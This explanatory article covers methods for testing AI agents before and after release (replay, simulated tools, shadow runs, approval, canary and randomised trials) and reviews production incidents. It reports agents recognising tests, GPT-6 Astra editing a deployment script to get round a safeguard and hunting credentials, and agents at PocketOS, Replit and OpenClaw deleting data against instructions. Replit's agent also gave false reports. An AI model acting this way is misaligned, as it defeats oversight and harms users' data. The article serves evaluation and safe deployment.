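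The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software used in production. The two kinds of error can cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

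OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of only a factor of 1.2 when the company replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. That figure covers prohibited content but not calculator hacking, so it doesn't show that the worst errors are gone. The change in software also made the new measurements incomparable with OpenAI's earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the company could not fairly check those forecasts.

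The shop can run the environment check before it has a candidate. It replays the current agent on last month's tickets and compares the rate of wrong refunds with the actual rate. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the shop should repair the simulation before using it on a new version. It can also replay both versions and compare the results with each other, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that any bias affecting both equally cancels out.

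Traffic errors are harder to remove, but replaying more recent conversations may help. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of the variation.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It can invalidate a test if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose the shop's candidate is strict about refunds when the customers look invented and generous when they look real. Its sandbox results would then poorly predict how much it refunds in production.

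Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment and, as a third measure, for any reasoning about how it was being graded or overseen, which the researchers call metagaming.

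| Measure | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8%, alignment tests only | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it misclassified as tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

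Replayed conversations looked much more like production. The detector labelled 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates. A major advantage of replay is that the shop doesn't have to make invented customers convincing.

A model that can detect a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. The detector was set to spot tests, while the model that wrote the replies was working on other tasks. In the coding and mathematics tests, the detector recognised nearly every transcript, but the monitor never found the model reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. A model that recognises a mathematics competition also has little reason to change its answer.

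The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is stronger for alignment tests than for replays. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues found that the model's statements of awareness seemed to affect its decisions more often in those tests than in replays. That finding relies on a monitor's interpretation of the model's reasoning. To measure the effect directly, a tester would have to change only the signs that the agent is being tested and see whether its actions changed.

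Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behavior. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is fake, the simulations are weaker evidence of danger.

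### Simulating the tools of an agent

A chat model can answer an old message from the text alone, but an agent also needs its tools to show the data as it was at the time. If the shop replays the cracked-kettle ticket with live tools, the order will show the refund that the old agent paid last week. The candidate may refuse the refund for that reason, or it may pay the customer a second time.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model invent the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. The simulator could consult four sources of information, all of which a shop could provide in some form:

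| Source | What it adds | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Identical calls get identical results, including past failures | The old agent's tool log for the ticket |
| The code as it was at the time | The simulator can run commands and report what happens | A copy of that day's order database |
| Tool calls from other conversations | Examples of what a response normally looks like | Logs of other order and payment checks |
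| Read-only access to outside services | Real answers to new questions | Permission to look up payments but not make them |

The original run helps most when the candidate takes the same steps as the old agent. If the old agent looked up the order for a kettle and the candidate looks up the customer's last five orders, the simulator needs a copy of the database, or the results it returns will be guesses.

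To test the simulator, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two versions of the same final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four sources, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result is specific to that pair. A stronger judge might find differences that GPT-5.4 missed. In a later test with Astra as the candidate and GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won only 42.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been a better judge, or Astra's work may have been easier to distinguish from the older models' work in the original records.

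A convincing simulation can still get the crucial fact wrong, such as the price of a kettle, so comparing rates of misbehaviour is more informative than judging how convincing the simulation is. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, its rates were similar to the real ones, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

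A company would want to find failures like the flagged cases before giving an agent more authority. In one, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy the changes. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, though it had fewer flags overall.

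Some of the drop in flags may reflect weaker detection rather than better behavior. The monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra's contain less incriminating information than Sol's.

In 9.6% of the replays, Astra also said it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had said this, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the suspicions the models stated, but unstated suspicions could still have contributed to it.

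### What a single replayed turn cannot show

In most of these experiments, the candidate continues a conversation that another model began. If the old agent has already checked the customer's identity, the replay can't show whether the candidate would have done so. Choosing messages from every stage of a conversation helps, because some replays start before the check. But the shop never sees a conversation that the candidate has handled from beginning to end.

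The customer can't respond to the candidate either, so the shop has to stop after one reply or continue with a simulated customer, which is less realistic. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting misbehaviour in chats, so the finding may not apply to refunds, which often depend on what the customer says next.

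Replaying one turn of a coding agent covers more than replaying one chat reply, because the turn can include many tool calls. It may still miss problems that develop over hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model whose failures were missed by the company's existing tests and appeared only during limited internal use.

Old traffic also lacks requests that customers would make only to the new agent. If the candidate can arrange exchanges and the old agent couldn't, last month's tickets will contain few good tests of exchanges. The shop would have to write those cases itself or wait for a trial on live requests.

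Replay also misses failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and most companies have far fewer conversations to replay. If the shop replayed 5,000 tickets, it would expect to see fewer than two cases of a misbehaviour as common as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4.

### Replay with public conversations

Researchers outside AI companies rarely have access to production conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT and people who agreed to have their chats published in return for free access.

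Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%. So WildChat can help distinguish common problems from rare ones, but it is a poor guide to small differences between models.

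Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested the effect of this on five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

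Public conversations also let researchers compare models from competing companies on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

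That agreement is hard to interpret. Petri is meant to detect serious misalignment, whereas WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures such as false claims may drive both rankings. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

WildChat is much less useful for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the long tasks agents carry out with tools. A shop choosing a model for its refund agent would do better to replay its own tickets, even if it has only a few thousand.

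## Trials in the real environment

Replaying old tickets can't show how today's customers respond to the agent, or what happens when an employee changes an order while the agent is working on it. To find out, the shop has to connect the agent to its live systems. It can do this in four ways, which differ mainly in who bears the consequences of a mistake.

| Trial | What the agent may do | What the shop records | Who a mistake can harm | What should stop the trial |
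|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Read live records and propose actions | Proposals next to the employees' decisions | Nobody through a refund, but customers' data could leak | Any change to a live record |
| Approval of each action | Act once an employee agrees | Approvals, edits, rejections and reasons | Customers and the shop, if the employee misses an error | Reviewers who miss planted errors |
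| Canary release | Act alone on a small share of requests | Actions, complaints and corrections | That share of customers, and the shop | A severe error, or more errors than a limit set beforehand |
| Randomised comparison | Act alone on requests picked by chance | The same outcomes for both versions | Customers who get the worse version | The same limits, or clear evidence that one version is worse |

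### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, tools that only read, such as the order lookup, work as usual. Tools that change something record the proposed action without carrying it out. The shop can enforce this with read-only credentials, so a mistake in the scaffold can't trigger a refund.

A shadow run uses the shop's data as it is, so it can reveal problems that the sandbox's builders didn't think of. For example, the shop may discover that the policy page the agent reads is a week behind the policy its employees follow, or that the agent's account can't open orders from a partner's website.

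The shop then compares the agent's proposals with what the employees did. When they disagree, the employee may be the one who is wrong. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 tickets. A manager reviews those 80 without knowing who made which decision, and sides with the employee on 50 and the agent on 30. The agent was therefore wrong on at least 5% of tickets, not 8%. The true figure could be higher because both may have made the same mistake on some of the other 920, so the manager should check a sample of those too.

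Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose shadow runs for agents that map disasters from satellite images. They would also record how often the agent usefully declines a task and how much of the analysts' time it saves. They note that nobody has published a shadow run of such an agent.

The comparison works only while the agent does what the employee did. Consider the cracked kettle again:

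1. The employee and the agent both check the customer's identity.
2. Both look up the order and find the kettle.
3. The employee pays the $42 refund. The agent proposes asking for a photograph first.
4. The customer thanks the employee and leaves.

The customer never sees the agent's request for a photograph, so doesn't send one. From step 3 onwards, the live conversation follows from a decision the agent didn't make, so the shop can't tell whether the agent would have accepted a blurred picture or refunded the right amount, or whether the customer would have given up.

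In a shadow run, the agent often diverges from the employee's path on long tickets. If the agent matches the employee on 90% of steps, the two are still on the same path at the tenth step in only 39% of tickets (0.9⁹). Those are probably the easier tickets, because the agent and the employee agreed on every earlier step. A shadow run therefore provides the least evidence about the late steps of difficult tickets.

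As in replay, the shop can restart the agent from the real conversation after every message or have a simulated customer reply to the agent. Neither workaround shows how the agent would handle a real customer from beginning to end.

Timing can also distort the comparison. If the agent runs after the employee has acted, it may refuse a refund because the order already shows one, as in a replay with live tools. The shop can avoid this by running the agent just before the employee acts.

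A shadow run can also end without any useful evidence. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of a monitor meant to catch an agent's false reports. The developers set the conditions for switching it on before they looked at the data, so that they couldn't adjust the conditions to suit the results. But too little happened during the live period to score the monitor, and in an offline test it caught none of four new cases. At one point, a deployed version of the monitor was doing nothing and gave no error message. The shop should plant a few test tickets to confirm that its shadow agent is running, and it shouldn't count a week without unusual requests as a success.

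### Approval of each action

Once employees approve the agent's actions, customers reply to the agent and its refunds change the shop's records, so the shop can see the later steps that the shadow run left out.

A trial in the real environment can also reveal unwritten rules. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an eight-day, 16-run pilot of an agent that helps maintain recommendation systems. The people approving its work sometimes based their decisions on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze, neither of which was in the agent's instructions. A sandbox could test for these only if its builders already knew about them.

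The record needs to show what reviewers changed and why, as well as whether they approved. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that proposes a credit above a set threshold. A reviewer rewrites the message, changes the amount and gives goodwill as the reason. The new amount passes a second threshold, so another reviewer has to agree. CHAP stores the edit and the reason, and distinguishes an agent that declines a case from one that times out. If the shop saved only the final version, it would count the ticket as a success even though the agent had proposed the wrong amount.

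Refusing an agent's requests also shows how it reacts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, one person refused several requests, watched the agent continue in another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

The main weakness of this stage is that people approve requests by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

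The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. Testers who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner, so part of the decline may come from differences between testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

Reviewers did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions as they came up stopped about 60% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for, letting through 96 of 238. Because results vary this much between studies, the shop has to test its own reviewers and can't rely on a figure from someone else's study.

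The best evidence from real work is in *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects, and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Across 11,429 reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last.

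Better code could explain some of the rise in approval, since the agents received updates during the study and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. Two findings make habit a more likely explanation. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents may still have improved, and approval rates fell among 28% of the reviewers.

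Approval by habit also makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose it proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one:

| Wrong refunds that reviewers catch | Rejections | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 4.5% |
| 17% | 8 or 9 | 0.85% |
| 5% | 2 or 3 | 0.25% |

If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, the agent would appear more than three times as reliable even though it hadn't changed. An organization that relied on the rejection rate would then give the agent more authority when its reviewers were reading less carefully.

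To correct for this, the shop can plant wrong proposals among the real ones and block them before they take effect, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%, and reject 15 of 1,000 real proposals, the agent probably made about 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50 mistakes. With only 40 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 83. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

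The same source suggests recording how long approvals take, but a long wait doesn't prove that anyone was reading. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became rarer, perhaps because reviewers had longer queues.

Reviewers may also pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This shows that people engage with plans more often, but not that they catch more mistakes in them, since some of the rejections must be matters of taste.

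Reviewers also need enough information to judge each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The refund agent's reviewer should see the customer's name, the amount, the relevant line of the policy and any earlier refunds on the order. Without that history, three $90 refunds for the same television could each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each proposed action to the earlier ones and shows their combined result.

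### Actions the shop can and cannot try

Before it lets the agent act alone, the shop has to decide which actions it can afford to get wrong.

A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. If the agent tries to delete old orders, the database tool can first show that the command would remove 412 records, and an employee or a fixed rule can block the deletion if the number is too high. The real action may still have a different result. Someone may add orders before the deletion runs, or a customer's bank may reject a payment that passed its dry run.

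A cap on refunds limits the loss from the agent's mistakes but doesn't prevent them. The shop needs a cap for each refund, each customer and each day. If the agent handles 200 tickets in a month with only a $100 cap on each, it could lose $20,000. Adding a daily limit of $300 would reduce the maximum loss to about $9,000, and an alarm when the agent reaches that limit would reduce it further.

The shop can also replace a permanent action with one it can reverse. It can pay refunds as store credit, hold bank payments for an hour, or hide deleted records for 30 days before removing them. But this changes the agent's job slightly, since customers may argue more about store credit than about cash. The shop also can't easily take credit back once a customer has spent it.

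Some actions have no reversible substitute. If a shop's agent emails one customer's address to another, restoring last night's backup won't undo the disclosure. The shop can forbid these actions or keep requiring approval for them. Anthropic does both. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

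Whether an action can be undone can depend on where it takes place. Uploading code to a team's private storage is routine, but uploading the same code to a public site leaks it. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore argues that permission requests should show whether the user can undo the particular action, instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky.

### Canary releases

In a canary release, the agent pays refunds immediately on perhaps 2% of requests. The shop can then see problems that the approval step had hidden or prevented. For instance, the warehouse software may issue its own refund when a parcel comes back damaged. When an employee took ten minutes to approve each refund, the warehouse's refund showed up before the agent's was paid. An agent that pays within seconds may do so before the warehouse's refund shows up, and the customer receives the money twice.

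As an alternative, AWS mentions blue/green deployment, in which the shop keeps a complete copy of the old version running alongside the new one and switches between them. With both methods, the shop can return to the old version within minutes. But the old version then has to work with whatever the new one left behind, including half-finished conversations, wrong notes on customers' accounts and promises the shop may have to keep.

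The shop also needs warning signs that appear quickly. It may discover a wrong refund only when the accountant checks the books at the end of the month, and by then the agent could have repeated the mistake many times. The shop can check the number of refunds per hour, the total paid and second refunds on the same order every minute, although these are less precise signs of a mistake. The canary has to run longer when failures are rarer.

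### Trials with whole businesses

The most detailed public accounts of agents acting alone come from small shops. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, the shop in the first phase, in early 2025, was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. The trial was partly simulated, because Claudius's emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers. They also restocked the shelves.

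The shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost money. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who soon asked for tungsten cubes and talked the agent into discounts. Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers got the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

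Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the trial, which used newer models and expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

The agent remained easy to trick. It was ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered someone a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A sandbox could have included these cases, but only if its designers had anticipated them.

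In the second phase, Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent that had to approve its financial decisions. The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and, as Anthropic points out, had many of the same blind spots, so a second agent of this kind is a poor replacement for an employee who has to approve every decision.

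Real customers' behavior also changes during a trial. After some months, Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking the shop, so the company handed an installation to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. If the trial had continued only with the bored employees, good results would have been misleading.

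Andon Labs started two larger trials in April 2026. In one, an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, manages a San Francisco shop with three employees, a $100,000 budget and a debit card. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel.

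In Stockholm, an agent running on Google's Gemini manages a café. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month the agent had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and sometimes failed to order bread. A member of Andon Labs' staff suspected that the agent lost track of earlier orders once they fell outside its context window. An hour-long sandbox test would probably not reveal this problem.

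Luna's finances are less clear. Entrepreneur reported after four months that the shop was down $62,000. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported after five months that just over $60,000 of the budget remained, and that the shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent a similar amount on the AI model. The two reports are hard to reconcile, and one outlet may have confused the loss with the balance. Either way, the figures are weak evidence about Luna's ability as a manager, because five months of rent at $7,500 a month comes to nearly twice the revenue, and a human manager might have lost money too.

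These trials can harm employees as well as customers. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The company has also stepped in several times when Luna overlooked labour rules. These interventions protect people but make it harder to see what the agent would have done alone.

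The first dismissal at the shop is an example. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its policies and consider whether the employee was a good fit. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Someone who saw only the final decision would think Luna had enforced its own rules. A company should record each such intervention as something the agent failed to do.

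### Randomised comparisons

None of these trials had a comparison group. After Claudius got a manager, its discounts fell by about 80%. But Anthropic also changed Claudius's instructions and tools, and customers grew tired of asking for deals, so the manager's contribution is unknown. Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable despite the manager.

Comparing users who chose different versions has a similar problem. Among coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But the people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work. The figures also leave out unflagged sessions. If sessions with the automated check were flagged three times as often, the harm per session would be about the same in both groups.

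The shop can avoid these problems by choosing some of its customers, randomly assigning half to the old version and half to the new one, and running both versions over the same weeks. A sale, a postal strike or a slow payment service then affects both groups alike.

Assigning customers is better than assigning tickets, because a customer who gets an easy refund today may ask for another tomorrow. The shop should also count each ticket in the group it was assigned to, even if the agent passes it to an employee. Otherwise, a version that handed over every hard case would look excellent. The person who checks the refunds shouldn't know which version paid them.

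The main drawback of a randomised comparison is that it needs many tickets. If the old version gets 5% of refunds wrong and the new one 4%, the shop needs about 6,700 tickets in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 10,000 tickets a month, this would take about six weeks even if every ticket went to one of the two versions. The method is therefore better suited to measuring common mistakes than severe failures that occur once in thousands of tickets, which would take far longer.

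Random assignment also can't stop the groups from influencing each other. If customers post online that the shop no longer asks for photographs, people in both groups will make false claims. The comparison may then show little difference between the versions, even though the new one has raised the cost of both.

### Legal rules for live tests

A refund agent doesn't normally need special permission for a trial, though privacy and consumer law still apply. The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing whether people can repay a loan. Andon Labs' café agent in Stockholm did high-risk work of this kind when it helped to hire the café's staff. According to Fortune (2026), it screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made job offers.

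Article 60 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, allows providers to test many of these systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The provider must send a test plan to the national authority and get its approval, which generally counts as given if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and may be extended once for six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the provider must fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

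Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires informed consent from participants. The provider must explain the purpose and length of the test, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. The consent requirement protects them but can also bias the results, because people who agree to deal with an experimental agent may be more patient or more used to computers than those who refuse. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed some of its duties, so a company planning a test should check the current text and dates.

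In 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme for financial firms that are nearly ready to release an AI system. The regulator and its technical partner advise each firm on how to test and monitor the system with real customers. The firm remains responsible for following the regulator's rules and for any harm to its customers.

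## Production failures and the tests that missed them

Many agents reach live data without such trials. For example, a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer can read the files there and use any passwords it finds. One such agent caused a well-documented failure at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms.

### PocketOS

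On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is by the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes.
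2. It ran into a problem with login details and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token, a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command with that token, and Railway's system obeyed without asking for confirmation.
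5. The volume held the production data and its backups, so both disappeared.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Published accounts differ on what the agent had been asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes a routine infrastructure optimisation in which the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Most reports rely on Crane's post, which mentions no clean-up command. A test with vague instructions would have helped if the agent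 misread such a command, but if it deleted something unasked, it needed a test in which an obstacle blocked its task.

Railway's account supports Crane on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the command and the stray token, and writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway could see the command in its own systems, but it presumably learned about the agent's instructions from Crane.

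Abdelwahab adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to those as well. The company recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

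Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make this choice clear. If the web-address token needed access to production, only a limit on the operations it could perform would have stopped it from deleting the volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards, when asked. The log of the agent's commands is better evidence.

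PocketOS could have found two of the weaknesses without running an agent. Deleting an empty test volume with the web-address token would have shown that the token allowed deletion, and trying to restore the volume would have shown that its backups were gone too.

The agent's part in the failure is harder to test. A sandbox would need a task with a broken login, a working token in an unrelated file and an imitation of Railway's delete command. Few designers would think to include the token. Replay is more promising, since OpenAI's replays of coding tasks showed GPT-6 Astra searching for credentials more often than its predecessor. A shadow run would have helped only if it intercepted every network request, because the agent wrote the delete request itself instead of using a tool with "delete" in its name.

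According to Crane, Railway's chief executive told him that the deletion should have been impossible and added, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent. If the chief executive meant those tests, they could not have caught another company's agent sending commands straight to Railway.

### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes software from plain-language descriptions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent also told him the data was unrecoverable, but Fortune (2025) reports he recovered it himself.

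Lemkin hadn't known that the preview and live versions of the app shared a database. He could have found out by adding an invented executive to the preview and looking for the entry in the live app. A sandbox test of the agent would have missed the problem, because the sandbox would have had its own database.

Testers could have checked in a sandbox whether the agent would obey the freeze. They would have told it to change nothing, shown it a bug that was easy to fix, and compared the files before and after. But a good result would have shown only that the agent usually obeys, and SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

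TechTarget quotes Lemkin as complaining on the eighth day of the project, before the deletion, that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false reports, including one about a software test. Those false reports were a good reason to take away the agent's write access until someone had compared its claims with the actual results.

### A production database in the wrong field

A developer reported on Reddit in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website while repairing it. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands by itself, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

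The agent used Prisma, a program for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma may need a "shadow database" for this, a disposable copy unrelated to a shadow run. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database instead. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), from Prisma's maker, explains that the program empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking.

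The command reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated instructions that didn't include them. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page says the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The evidence for the incident is the developer's own account.

This failure could have passed several of the usual checks. The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison, so a person approving each action might well have allowed it. A shadow run that blocks changes but lets the agent read could have classed the command as a read and executed it. A sandbox would have revealed the mistake only if it contained a second database standing in for production and the grader checked both databases afterwards. A read-only password for the live database would have prevented the loss.

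### A trial on a small inbox

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had first used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox, which it managed well for weeks. In February 2026, she asked it to suggest what to delete from her real inbox and to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting emails anyway. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

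Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost. In compaction, the scaffold shortens the earlier conversation to make room. Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one.

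The agent's weeks of success on the test inbox were weak evidence of how it would handle an inbox too big for its memory. Filling the test inbox with thousands of copied emails would have triggered compaction where it could do no harm. Similarly, the shop should test its refund agent on the longest tickets in its records as well as on typical ones. It should also try to stop the agent halfway through a harmless job from whatever device its employees would use in an emergency.

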